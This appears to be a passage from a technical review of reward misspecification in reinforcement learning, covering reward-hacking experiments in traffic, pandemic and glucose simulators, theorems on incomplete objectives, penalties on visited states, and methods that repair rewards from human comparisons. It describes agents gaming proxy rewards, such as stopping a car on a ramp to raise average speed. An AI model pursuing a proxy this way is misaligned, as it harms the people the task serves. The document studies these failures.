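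Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Networks above a certain size learned to stop the automated car on the ramp and leave it there. Suppose there are nineteen cars on the motorway and one on the ramp, and that merging would slow all twenty to 80 km/h. If the ramp car stays stopped, the others can continue at 90 km/h, and the average speed of all twenty rises to 85.5 km/h. The people in the stopped car and anyone queueing behind it never arrive, so the average commute time grows for as long as the simulation runs.

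Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change a phase transition. Someone who tested only the smaller networks would have seen cars merging normally, and the trend in those networks' scores would have given little warning of how a larger network would behave.

In the pandemic simulator, the proxy reward covered health and the economy but not politics. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before many people were in intensive care, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because strict rules without visible illness may provoke unrest. Some public health officials would probably prefer the larger networks' policy, so whether it counts as a failure depends heavily on how much weight the researchers gave political cost in the true reward.

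Making the agents more capable in ways other than enlarging their networks could also lower the true reward. Finer control over acceleration did so in traffic, and more testing for infection did so slightly in the pandemic. In Riverraid, the proxy that underweights smooth movement did no harm as networks grew, but longer training on it first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

Most of these proxies looked reasonable by a standard statistical check. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 simulated runs of each agent. It was usually clearly positive, even for agents whose true reward had dropped, and was negative only for the speed proxy on the on-ramp.

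### Which glucose reward is the true one?

Later papers reverse the glucose case in the table, so it is easy to misread. Pan and colleagues use health risk, measured with Kovatchev's function, as the proxy, and the expected cost to a patient who has trouble paying as the true reward. They price an emergency visit for low blood glucose at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 units. Larger networks reduced the risk of low glucose but used so much more insulin that treatment became more expensive overall. The paper's summary table gives the objective as minimising health risk, although the text makes cost the true reward.

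*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the same simulator with the objectives reversed. Its true reward is the patient's health, and its proxy emphasises the cost of insulin. An agent that spends freely on insulin to keep a patient safe is therefore a failure in the first paper but close to ideal in the second. Anyone comparing the two papers' results needs to check which version each figure comes from.

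Most people would put health first, but some patients ration insulin because of its price, and for them cost is part of the problem. The simulator's equations don't include prices, so more accurate equations wouldn't determine which reward is correct.

### When an omission must do harm

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give conditions under which optimizing an incomplete objective always leads to a bad outcome. They describe the world as a list of $L$ attributes, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, and assume that a person's utility $U(s)$ rises with each one. Resources are limited, so only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, where $C$ also rises with every attribute. Once the resources are fully used, increasing one attribute means decreasing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

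The agent gets a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. It changes the world gradually and eventually pushes the proxy as high as it will go. If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy must be at its minimum. Otherwise, the agent could reduce a missing attribute a little, use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy counts, and push the proxy even higher.

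Their example is a system that recommends content and has four attributes, which are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose those two start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and nothing can fall below zero. Utility is then 16. As the agent moves resources towards revenue and engagement, utility rises until it reaches 20, when all four attributes equal 5. The proxy is then 10 but can still reach 14.1, so the agent continues. It ends with diversity and well-being at zero and utility at 14.1, which is lower than at the start. Because the proxy rises throughout, it can't be used to tell when the agent should stop.

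The loss in this example is modest because of the floors at zero. A second theorem covers what happens when floors can be much lower. Choose any level of utility, however bad. If the floor of a missing attribute is low enough, the agent will end up at or below that level. This is true of every incomplete proxy exactly when the set

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}$$

is compact for every $u$. In practice, compactness means that no attribute can run off towards infinity, up or down, while the person remains at least as satisfied as $u$.

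The condition fails if attributes can be traded one for one without limit. With two attributes, a utility of $s_1 + s_2$ and a resource limit of $s_1 + s_2 \le 10$, an agent could push the first to 1,000 and the second to −990 while utility stayed at 10. The condition holds when each further gain in one attribute requires a larger sacrifice of the other, as is usually the case when people try to increase speed on a full road.

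The theorem's other assumptions also fail in some of the simulators. It requires the attributes to compete, but in Riverraid they didn't. The proxy there rewarded staying alive without shooting, and planes that stayed alive longer passed more checkpoints and scored more points. The theorem also doesn't apply to a proxy that includes every attribute but gives them the wrong weights. It assumes that the agent maximises the proxy, but the small networks on the motorway fell well short of the maximum.

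Floors, or limits on how bad an outcome can get, matter most in practice. A car can wait on a ramp indefinitely, so its commute has no natural floor. An acceptability criterion such as a voltage band adds an artificial one, which limits the damage to voltage however hard the agent optimises. But it protects only what somebody thought to list. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly object that constraints in general replace the problem of writing a reward with the problem of writing the constraints. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose keeping unlisted attributes from changing much, or having a person revise the proxy as the world changes, which is one way to repair an objective with human feedback.

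### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

A designer who chooses average speed as a proxy is thinking of normal traffic, where higher speeds do mean shorter journeys. The method of Laidlaw and colleagues starts from this observation. They take a reference policy, such as a model of how people drive, and call a proxy $r$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ over the situations and actions that occur under that policy:

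$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[\frac{\tilde R - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} \cdot \frac{R - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R)}{\sigma_R}\right]$$

Here $R$ is the true reward and $\tilde R$ is the proxy. $J(\pi, R)$ is the average reward a policy earns, with earlier steps counting more, and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation under the reference policy. Reward hacking means that a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

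By this measure, average speed on the on-ramp correlates positively with the true reward, whereas Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation. The two results are compatible because Laidlaw and colleagues measured moments of human-like driving, while Pan and colleagues measured whole runs by their own agents. A proxy's correlation with the true reward can therefore depend on how the cars are driven.

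The definition leads to a lower bound on how much a new policy $\pi$ improves the true reward. Let $G$ be its gain in true reward over the reference policy and $\tilde G$ its gain in proxy reward, both in standard deviations. Then:

$$G \ge \frac{\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi \| \mu_{\text{ref}})}}{r}$$

Nobody can measure $G$ directly, but anyone can measure $\tilde G$. The square root is a penalty for behaving differently from the reference policy. It has two parts:

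- $1 - r^2$ measures how unreliable the proxy is. It is zero for a perfect proxy, so the penalty disappears.
- $\chi^2(\mu_\pi \| \mu_{\text{ref}})$ compares where the two policies spend their time. The occupancy measure $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the share of time that a policy spends in situation $s$ taking action $a$, and $\chi^2$ is the average of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{ref}} - 1$ over the new policy's time.

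Suppose a policy spends all its time in 40% of the situations that the reference policy meets, visiting each of them two and a half times as often. Its $\chi^2$ is 1.5. If the correlation between the proxy and true rewards is 0.8 and the proxy reward has risen by one standard deviation, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.33 standard deviations. If the policy spends all its time in only 20% of those situations for the same gain in proxy reward, $\chi^2$ is 4 and the bound drops to −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. If the policy does anything that the reference policy never does, the bound doesn't apply.

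An agent that maximises the proxy minus this penalty can avoid reward hacking but may not improve on the reference policy. For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a small problem in which some policy beats the reference policy on both the proxy and the true reward, but the bound never rises above zero.

### Why visited states matter more than action probabilities

Developers often keep a new policy close to an old one by comparing the probabilities that each assigns to every action. This is standard when they train language models on human preferences. It works there because each prompt gets a single response, so comparing action probabilities is equivalent to comparing the states the policies lead to. The two comparisons are not equivalent when the effects of actions build up over time. An agent that gives slightly less insulin than the old policy every five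 minutes has similar action probabilities, but after a day the patient's glucose may be far outside the healthy range.

Small differences in action probabilities can add up to large differences in the states a policy reaches. Suppose the reference policy has a 1% chance of leaving a safe state at each step and a new policy has a 2% chance. After 100 steps, the reference policy has a 37% chance of still being in the safe state, compared with 13% for the new one. Laidlaw and colleagues use a problem of this type to prove that a very broad class of penalties on action probabilities can't guarantee any improvement in true reward.

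Pan and colleagues had already encountered a version of this problem when they tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's action probabilities with those of a trusted policy. On the on-ramp with the speed proxy, detectors that averaged the differences over a run scored 53% and 55%, where guessing scores 50%. A detector that used the range of the differences scored 71% there, but only 57% when the proxy had the wrong scope.

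To compare visited states instead, Laidlaw and colleagues train a second neural network to tell which policy produced a given situation and action. Its output estimates the logarithm of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{ref}}$, and the training program subtracts a penalty proportional to the ratio itself. A KL divergence penalty grows only with the logarithm. If the agent visits a situation a hundred times as often as the reference policy, the first penalty is proportional to 100 and the second to 4.6.

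They tested the method in the three scientific simulators. For traffic, the reference policy imitates the Intelligent Driver Model; for glucose, a conventional insulin controller; and for the pandemic, a mixture of hand-written rules and strategies that governments used. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. All are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
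|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| With $\chi^2$ penalty on action probabilities | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| With $\chi^2$ penalty on visited states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The learned policy was much worse than the reference policy in all three simulators without a penalty, and better in all three with the penalty on visited states and actions. The choice of penalty made little difference in the traffic simulator but a large difference in the glucose simulator, where the penalty on action probabilities gave no improvement.

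In the traffic and glucose tasks, the method closed about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward, but only 11% in the pandemic task. The best variant for the pandemic task, a KL penalty on states alone, scored −10.24, which closed 21% of the gap. A likely reason is that much better pandemic policies behave very differently from the ones the reference policy copied, and the penalty discourages such differences.

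The reference policy supplies information that neither the simulator nor the proxy contains. People don't park on ramps, so an agent that has to spend its time in similar situations doesn't either, even though nobody wrote a rule against it. In effect, existing practice fills in part of the specification, but the agent also inherits the faults of that practice.

The table shows results for the best penalty weight, which Laidlaw and colleagues selected using the true reward. A developer without access to the true reward could easily choose the wrong weight. In traffic, a quarter of the best weight gave −54.35 thousand, almost as bad as no penalty.

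### Preparing for the worst true reward

If all anyone knows about the true reward is its correlation with the proxy, many different rewards could be the true one. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train an agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. They imagine an adversary who sees the agent's policy and then picks the true reward, subject to the correlation being $r$. Roughly speaking, the adversary gives low rewards to whatever the agent does more often than the reference policy. The worst case has an exact formula, so the agent can maximise it directly:

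$$r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde R] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \| \mu_{\text{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde R]^2}$$

The proxy $\tilde R$ is scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. In the example above, with a correlation of 0.8 and a gain of one standard deviation, the newer formula gives 0.38 for the policy that keeps to 40% of the usual situations, compared with 0.33 from the earlier bound. For the policy that keeps to 20%, it gives −0.24 instead of −0.25. When the proxy reward has risen, the two formulas cross zero at the same point, so the same policies are certain to be improvements under both, but the newer one is more accurate about the size of the change.

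Liu and colleagues also have a version for cases where the designer knows which features the true reward depends on, such as speed and commuting time, but not their weights. The adversary then chooses the weights, and its choices show which features the agent is neglecting. Liu and colleagues didn't use this version for glucose, partly because choosing the right health measures takes clinical knowledge.

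They retrained both methods in the same simulators, with reference policies that score slightly differently from those in the table above:

| True reward | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 |
| Laidlaw and colleagues' method | −666 | −12.84 | −49.7 |
| Worst-case method | −750 | −11.01 | −48.2 |
| Worst-case method with known features | −675 | −9.90 | – |

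The newer method achieves higher true reward in the pandemic, slightly higher in glucose and lower in traffic. Its main advantage is in the worst case. In traffic, with a correlation of 0.3, its worst possible true reward was 268 standard deviations below that of the reference policy, compared with about 51,000 for the older method at a matching setting. In glucose, with a correlation of 0.9, the gaps were 1.7 and 255 standard deviations. All four values are below the reference policy, so the theorems did not guarantee an improvement for either method in these runs, and the improvements in the table are experimental results.

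The results also depend on the correlation the developer assumes. Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, and their method beat the reference policy at only two of them in the traffic simulator and three in each of the others. In the glucose simulator, a value of 0.1 led to a score of −169.3 thousand, more than twice as bad as the reference policy's, even though assuming a low correlation should make the agent cautious. A truly cautious agent would have copied the reference policy and matched its score, so the cause may be errors in estimating how often each policy visits each situation.

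One way to choose the value without knowing the true reward is to pick the one with the best worst case. In all three simulators, the value chosen this way beat the reference policy. Another option is to have people score a sample of situations and estimate the correlation from their scores.

### What stronger optimisers change

Reinforcement learning is a fairly weak optimiser in these simulators, and a language model has done better. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro the code that defines the observations, the possible actions and the reward, but no description of how the simulated world responds. The model wrote ten policies as ordinary programs. The researchers ran each one in the simulator and returned the best to the model with its score. The model then commented on that policy and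 wrote ten more.

The programs are sets of rules that the language model refines from round to round. In the traffic and glucose tasks, they earned more reward than the best policy that reinforcement learning found within its training budget. In the pandemic task, the language model needed less than a sixtieth as much simulated experience as reinforcement learning. The method did poorly on most tasks that require fine control of a simulated robot's joints. The language model probably knew something about these tasks beforehand, since the simulators are public and descriptions of them are likely to be in its training data. That makes the comparison uneven, but the agent is just as capable, so a developer whose objective is incomplete is no better off.

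Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill measured success by the reward they gave the model, so the experiment doesn't show whether its policies also did well by a truer reward. A language model may have learned from its training data that drivers want to reach their destination, and it might avoid blocking a ramp for that reason. But the instructions ask for the highest possible reward, and each round keeps the program that scores best. If one of the ten programs parks a car on the ramp and gets a higher average speed, the model will build on that program.

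A proxy that seemed safe with one optimiser may therefore fail with a better one, even if nobody changes the simulator or the reward. The speed proxy would have passed tests on the on-ramp with small networks. A proxy could also fail when a developer replaces reinforcement learning with a language model, and the failure could appear after a single round of feedback instead of a long training run.

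One response is to limit how hard the agent optimises, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several proposals for doing so. Pan and colleagues' results with smaller networks show that this can work. But it is hard to know where to stop when the proxy keeps rising smoothly after utility has peaked, as it did in the recommendation example. Too strict a limit gives up real gains, and finding the right one requires some knowledge of the true reward.

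A penalty on visited states is more selective, but it may be hard to combine with a language model. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill suspect that their method would struggle if the reward were a neural network, because the language model couldn't reason about it in words, and Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty comes from a neural network. Developers could instead run each finished program in the simulator and discard any that spends its time in states the reference policy rarely visits. They could also read the program, which they can't usefully do with a trained network. In a short program, they would easily spot a rule that makes a car stop on the ramp and stay there, but not one that gives slightly too little insulin.

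## How much human feedback is still needed once a model is given?

An incomplete reward can still be right about most behaviour. Average speed, for example, is a reasonable measure of ordinary motorway driving. A developer can therefore treat the written reward as a first draft and ask people about the behaviour it gets wrong. Researchers have tried two ways of doing this in the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators. One corrects the draft using comparisons of simulated runs, while the other learns trade-offs from comparisons of hypothetical results. In both cases, a computer program made the comparisons instead of people. The experiments therefore show how many comparisons the methods need, but not whether people could make them.

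### A written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argued that an agent should treat a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, not as the definition. Designers have particular conditions in mind when they write a reward, and they choose one that works well there. If $w^*$ stands for the true weights and $\tilde w$ for the written ones, the probability that the designer writes $\tilde w$ is:

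$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\left(\beta \, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \tilde w\right]\right)$$

Here $\xi$ is what an agent trained on $\tilde w$ does in the conditions the designer had in mind, and $\phi$ counts the features of that behaviour, such as time spent on grass. The number $\beta$ is higher for designers who make fewer mistakes. The agent infers from $\tilde w$ which true weights could have led the designer to write it.

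In one experiment, a robot has to reach a target and should prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer thinks only of maps with dirt and grass, so her reward doesn't mention lava. On those maps, a reward that punishes lava leads to the same behaviour as one that ignores it, so the two are equally likely to be what she meant. On new maps that were 5% lava, a robot that planned for the worst of the plausible rewards drove into lava less often than one that took the written reward literally.

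This caution also makes the robot avoid good things that nobody mentioned. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the agent would need to ask the designer follow-up questions. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) instead gathers more evidence by having the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments and then combining them.

Inverse reward design assumes that the written reward works well in the conditions it was written for. This assumption fails in the on-ramp example, where large networks trained to maximise average speed blocked the ramp the reward was meant for. In such cases, a person has to look at the behaviour and object to it.

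### Correcting the draft

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues published a method for this in October 2025, called Preference-Based Reward Repair. It writes the true reward as the proxy reward plus a correction $g$:

$$r(s, a, s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s, a, s') + g(s, a, s')$$

The reward here also depends on the next state $s'$. Any true reward can be written this way, whatever the draft. The method saves effort only if the correction is easier to learn than a whole reward.

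The correction is a neural network that starts at zero. Each round has four steps:

1. The agent trains on the current reward.
2. The developer runs the new policy and a reference policy in the simulator and records several runs of each.
3. A person compares runs of the new policy with runs of the reference policy.
4. A program refits the correction to all the comparisons so far.

On the motorway, the first round produces an agent that parks on the ramp, while the reference policy merges because it imitates human drivers. When the person prefers the merging runs, they give feedback on exactly the behaviour that the draft gets wrong.

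A comparison shows which run should score higher, but not which score to change. Suppose the draft gives 5 points to a run with a blocked ramp and 3 to a run with merging. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a person prefers merging is then only 12%. Taking 4 points from the blocked run raises it to 88%, and so does adding 4 points to the merging run. The training loss has three parts, which together favour taking points away:

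$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}^{+} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}^{-}$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual penalty for ranking pairs differently from the person.
- $\mathcal{L}^{+}$ applies to pairs that the draft already ranked correctly. It is the average of $g^2$ summed over both runs, so it discourages changes to either score.
- $\mathcal{L}^{-}$ applies to pairs that the draft ranked wrongly. It is the average of $g^2$ for the preferred run only, which leaves the program free to lower the score of the rejected run.

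In the example, adding 4 points to the merging run adds a penalty of 16 under $\mathcal{L}^{-}$, while subtracting 4 from the blocked run adds none. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ each equal 10 divided by the number of pairs the draft ranked correctly. They shrink as that number grows, so the comparisons can eventually raise a score that the draft set too low.

A small test world where an agent has to water tomatoes shows why lowering the score of bad behaviour works better than adding reward for what the reference policy does. The reference policy waters only three of the tomatoes. With the usual loss alone, the program kept adding reward for those three because the reference runs kept winning the comparisons, and the agent learned to copy the reference policy. Lowering the score of bad behaviour leaves the agent free to try things that neither policy has done.

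### How many comparisons it took

The number of comparisons per round is the square of the number of recordings from each policy:

| Simulator | Recordings from each policy | Comparisons per round | Comparisons in two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 19 | 361 | 722 |
| Glucose | 39 | 1,521 | 3,042 |
| Pandemic | 79 | 6,241 | 12,482 |

If each comparison took one minute, two rounds would take a person about 12 hours for traffic, 51 for glucose and 208 for the pandemic. A minute is optimistic for glucose, where each recording covers almost a week of readings and doses. However, there are far fewer recordings than comparisons, so a person could rank the recordings instead. Ranking the 38 traffic recordings from one round would settle all 361 comparisons, although one misjudged recording would then affect many of them.

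After two rounds, the repaired reward produced better policies than every alternative in the pandemic and glucose simulators. In traffic it did about as well as a reward learned from scratch. With more comparisons, it matched or beat every alternative in all three, and its policies did better than the reference policy. The alternatives included the penalty on visited states from Laidlaw and colleagues, with settings that the researchers chose by looking at the true reward. (In the glucose task, the draft puts cost first and the true reward is health.)

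The researchers later repeated the experiment with nine runs of each method. Repair's advantage over every alternative was statistically significant in at least one round in the pandemic and glucose simulators, but not in the traffic simulator. No alternative was significantly better than repair in any simulator once the comparisons had begun. A developer with a traffic problem therefore has only weak evidence for preferring repair to learning from scratch.

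Learning from scratch was also less stable, and more comparisons sometimes made the policy worse. In the tomato world, runs that visited more tomatoes always won their comparisons. After 1,800 comparisons, the learned reward function therefore gave the agent reward for being on any tomato square, and the agent went to one tomato and stayed there.

### What the draft and the reference policy contribute

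In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) also add a learned correction to a written reward, but they use the usual loss and no reference policy. This worked well on simulated robot arms, including in a button-pressing task where they made 10% of the simulated answers wrong. The arm succeeded in 98.8% of attempts with a simple hand-written draft of the reward, compared with 16.0% when it learned from comparisons alone. With 15% of answers wrong, the success rates were 46.0% and 2.3%.

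The same approach did much less well in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' tests. They suspect the drafts explain the difference. A draft that rewards a robot for moving its hand towards an object leads it close to the goal, so people soon see useful behaviour to compare. A draft that rewards average speed leads to a blocked ramp. Comparing one blocked ramp with another teaches the agent little about merging, but the reference policy gives people different behaviour to compare.

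The reference policy doesn't have to be good. Replacing it with a randomly initialised network left the results largely unchanged, whereas the penalty on visited states needs a reasonably good reference policy. Feedback on a random policy's behaviour is only possible with a simulator, because no doctor would try random insulin doses on a patient.

The draft must contain some information about the task. In the tomato world, the method failed to reach near-optimal performance when the draft was a random network, and the researchers recommend learning from scratch in such cases. But a draft with a large gap can be enough. When the researchers removed vehicle speed from the true traffic reward and used the rest as the draft, one round of comparisons repaired it.

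### Limits of the repair

The simulated answers came from the Bradley-Terry model applied to the true reward, so they were based on the exact score of every recording and were wrong mainly when two scores were close. Doubling the noise, which would reduce accuracy on a pair from 90% to 75%, for example, made the results worse in the tomato world. Real people's mistakes could do more harm because they may be systematic. For example, people misjudge how quantities build up, so many might approve the same slow drift in glucose.

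The researchers also chose the network sizes and learning rates using comparisons that included runs from a policy trained on the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have. They tuned the alternatives the same way, so the ranking of methods may be fair, but all the results could be better than a developer would get.

Comparing every run with the reference policy also limits the method. Once the agent does better than the reference policy and the reward ranks it higher too, further answers lead to no corrections. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a small example in which the method stops at a policy that is better than the reference policy but not the best available. Their theory guarantees only that the agent will end up no worse than the reference policy, and it assumes unlimited, error-free comparisons. Making half of the comparisons between runs of the new policy eventually helped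 in the pandemic simulator, but it made later glucose policies worse.

The finished reward can also fail under longer training. When the researchers used it to train new policies for longer than they had during the repair, performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually deteriorated in the glucose simulator. They advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is hard to apply if the developer changes the type of optimiser, so collecting new comparisons after any such change is safer.

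### Comparing imagined results

Reward repair trains a new policy in every round, which can be slow. In September 2026, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues introduced Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), a two-stage method that learns a reward without running the simulator.

In the first stage, two copies of a language model, Gemini 3, hold a structured conversation, one playing a person with an interest in the task and the other a facilitator. They list objectives that people might have, drop any that can't be measured from the agent's observations, and write a short program to compute a feature for each of the rest. For the pandemic, these features might include the share of people who are critically ill and the strictness of the rules. The model also guesses the range of totals that each feature could reach over a whole run.

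The second stage finds a weight for each feature. A program makes up results by picking totals at random from the guessed ranges, and a labeller chooses between two of these results. The two differ in at most two features, which should make the choice easier. The program looks for pairs that are ranked differently by different rewards that fit the earlier answers, since the labeller's choices on those pairs will be the most informative.

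Suppose someone prefers no restrictions with 0.9% of people critically ill to a full lockdown with 0.2%. For them, a full lockdown is worse than an extra 0.7 percentage points of people being critically ill. If they also prefer a full lockdown with 0.2% critically ill to no restrictions with 1.4%, then a full lockdown is less bad than an extra 1.2 points. From these two answers, we know that they consider a full lockdown equivalent to an increase of somewhere between 0.7 and 1.2 points. In the simulator's true rewards, the equivalent increase is exactly 1 point.

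The researchers measured success with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced. It checks whether two rewards put pairs of runs in the same order. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the formula as:

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs on which the rewards agree and $Q$ the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ and $Y_0$ count pairs that only one reward scores as equal. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Without ties, a value of 0.74 means the rewards agree on 87% of pairs.

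The table compares EARS, using 2,000 simulated answers, with simply asking the language model to write the reward. The language model received either a description that a careful person might write or a more detailed one based on the true reward's code.

| True reward | EARS | Written from realistic description | Written from detailed description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose, health first | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
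| Glucose, cost first | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Pandemic, no political cost | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Traffic, speed only | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

EARS also reached 0.73 on the pandemic reward that includes political cost, where none of the written rewards was well aligned. When the researchers replaced the features from the first stage with raw observations, the glucose scores fell to 0.44 and 0.07.

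The written rewards did best when the true reward was simple, like average speed. They probably did poorly elsewhere because even the detailed descriptions left out important numbers. The glucose description mentions a non-linear penalty without giving its formula. The pandemic description mentions a political penalty for tightening rules when infections are very low, but leaves out the threshold of 0.5% of the population. A language model that writes the whole reward has to guess such numbers, whereas a labeller only has to choose the better of two results.

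A further experiment supports this explanation. The researchers gave the realistic description to a language model and had it answer EARS's questions in place of the simulated person. For the glucose reward that puts health first, this method scored 0.85, compared with 0.27 when the model wrote the reward from the same description. But with the detailed descriptions, it scored only 0.32 on the pandemic reward with political cost and 0.20 on the traffic reward that balances speed with safety.

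The results with simulated answers may be somewhat too high. The true rewards score real runs rather than imagined totals, so the researchers fitted a model to translate between the two, using the same 500 runs that they later used to measure agreement. The language model's answers don't have this problem.

Agreement on the order of runs also doesn't show how an agent trained on the rewards would behave, and the researchers didn't train any. Pan and colleagues found that a proxy could correlate well with the true reward even when the agent's policy was bad. The last row of the table calls for caution because its "true" reward is the average speed that leads agents to block the ramp. The realistic description of that reward even allows a car to wait on the ramp if this prevents a jam. EARS can reproduce a labeller's priorities, but it can't detect whether the labeller overlooked the people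 in the waiting car.

### What people decide and what the model predicts

Few studies, if any, appear to train an agent on direct comparisons by doctors or grid operators. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used no human labellers in either project and leave a study with experts to future work. They don't know whether people can judge imagined results that may be physically impossible. Cao and colleagues tested five volunteers, who answered 400 questions about a robot opening a window. The robot learned faster with a draft reward than without one, but the screen also showed the total reward for each clip, so the volunteers' answers weren't fully independent.

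Experts have judged results in other ways. According to *The Evolving Landscape of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics in Type 1 Diabetes*, 330 clinicians ranked two-week glucose records from 225 adults, and researchers fitted a score, the glycemia risk index, to the rankings. *Association between glycemia risk index and carotid intima-media thickness* gives the formula:

$$\text{GRI} = 3.0\,(\text{very low} + 0.8 \times \text{low}) + 1.6\,(\text{very high} + 0.5 \times \text{high})$$

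Each term in the index is the percentage of time a patient spends in one glucose range, so an hour at 50 mg/dL (very low) counts almost twice as much as an hour at 400 mg/dL (very high). Neither Kovatchev's function nor Magni's rates the low reading as worse. A glucose simulator can't settle this disagreement, but clinicians' rankings can at least show what experienced doctors think. The rankings don't show which patients later became ill. The researchers also built the index to help doctors read glucose records, not to train agents.

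Patients may weigh the same results differently from doctors. *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a questionnaire to set each patient's balance between a treatment's effectiveness and its toxicity. The answers give a preference score $H$, which the method turns into a weight between 0 and 1. A score of 0 weights both equally, and a score of 1 puts 84% of the weight on effectiveness. Patients' preferences matter most when the person choosing the reward doesn't live with the consequences, as when an insurer saves money on insulin and the patient has high glucose readings.

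*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) infers preferences from written accounts of patients' treatment instead of asking people directly. It scores the accounts and treats the higher-scoring course of treatment as the preferred one. This makes comparisons easy to obtain, but they can reflect only what the accounts and the scoring method include.

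People also have to notice when an outcome is missing from the simulator. Reward repair can't fix this with more comparisons. If the simulator doesn't record whether a drug needs a dedicated line into the vein, the correction has no input from which to learn that nurses object to such drugs. The first stage of EARS drops objectives it can't measure. Developers should keep a list of those objectives, because somebody must handle each one in another way.

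The model is better than a person at working out long-run consequences. Nobody can reliably add up the effects of thousands of insulin decisions by eye, but a simulator can summarise each policy by its predicted hours of low glucose, hours of high glucose and total insulin used, so that a clinician can compare two policies. If those predictions are wrong, the clinician may approve a harmful policy even after judging the summaries correctly.

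Power-grid researchers already divide the work in a similar way. *RL2Grid* bases its safety constraints and the rules of thumb that agents follow on operators' expertise. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023), an agent suggests several switching actions in under three seconds, and a human operator evaluates them and chooses one. Developers could record these choices as comparisons, which would give them expert feedback for little extra work.

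## What does validation of a model cover, and why do optimised agents leave that range?

A simulator's predictions about a real road or a real patient can be wrong, a possibility that the experiments on omission and on human feedback excluded by treating the simulator as the real world. A developer who relies on such predictions needs to know under what conditions they have been checked. Engineers and regulators have procedures for establishing that a model is credible for a stated use. An agent that searches for the best-scoring plan tends to end up outside that use, even when the checks were done well.

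### Checking a model

The first check is verification, which tests whether the program solves its equations correctly. In the earlier example, a 4-gram dose enters a volume of 20 litres and the kidneys clear 10 litres an hour. The exact concentration after six hours is 10 mg/L. The simplest numerical method gives 3.1 mg/L with one-hour steps and 9.2 mg/L with six-minute steps. Both runs use the same equation, so comparing their results with the exact answer reveals the numerical error without patient data.

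Validation compares the predictions with observations, as Haefliger and colleagues did when they tested their piperacillin model on 76 patients. A third activity, uncertainty quantification, estimates how much a prediction could vary given what isn't known exactly. If the kidneys in the example might clear between 8 and 12 litres an hour, the concentration after six hours could be anywhere from 18 down to 5.5 mg/L. The lower value is below the hospital's range, so the single prediction of 10 mg/L doesn't show whether the dose is acceptable.

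How much validation a model needs depends on the decision it supports. *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), known as V&V 40, is a standard for medical devices from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). It requires more credibility when a decision relies more heavily on the model and when a wrong decision would do more harm. The 2018 text is still current, and in 2026 ASME added a worked example, *VVUQ 40.1*, about finding which size of a knee-implant part is the worst case for fatigue testing.

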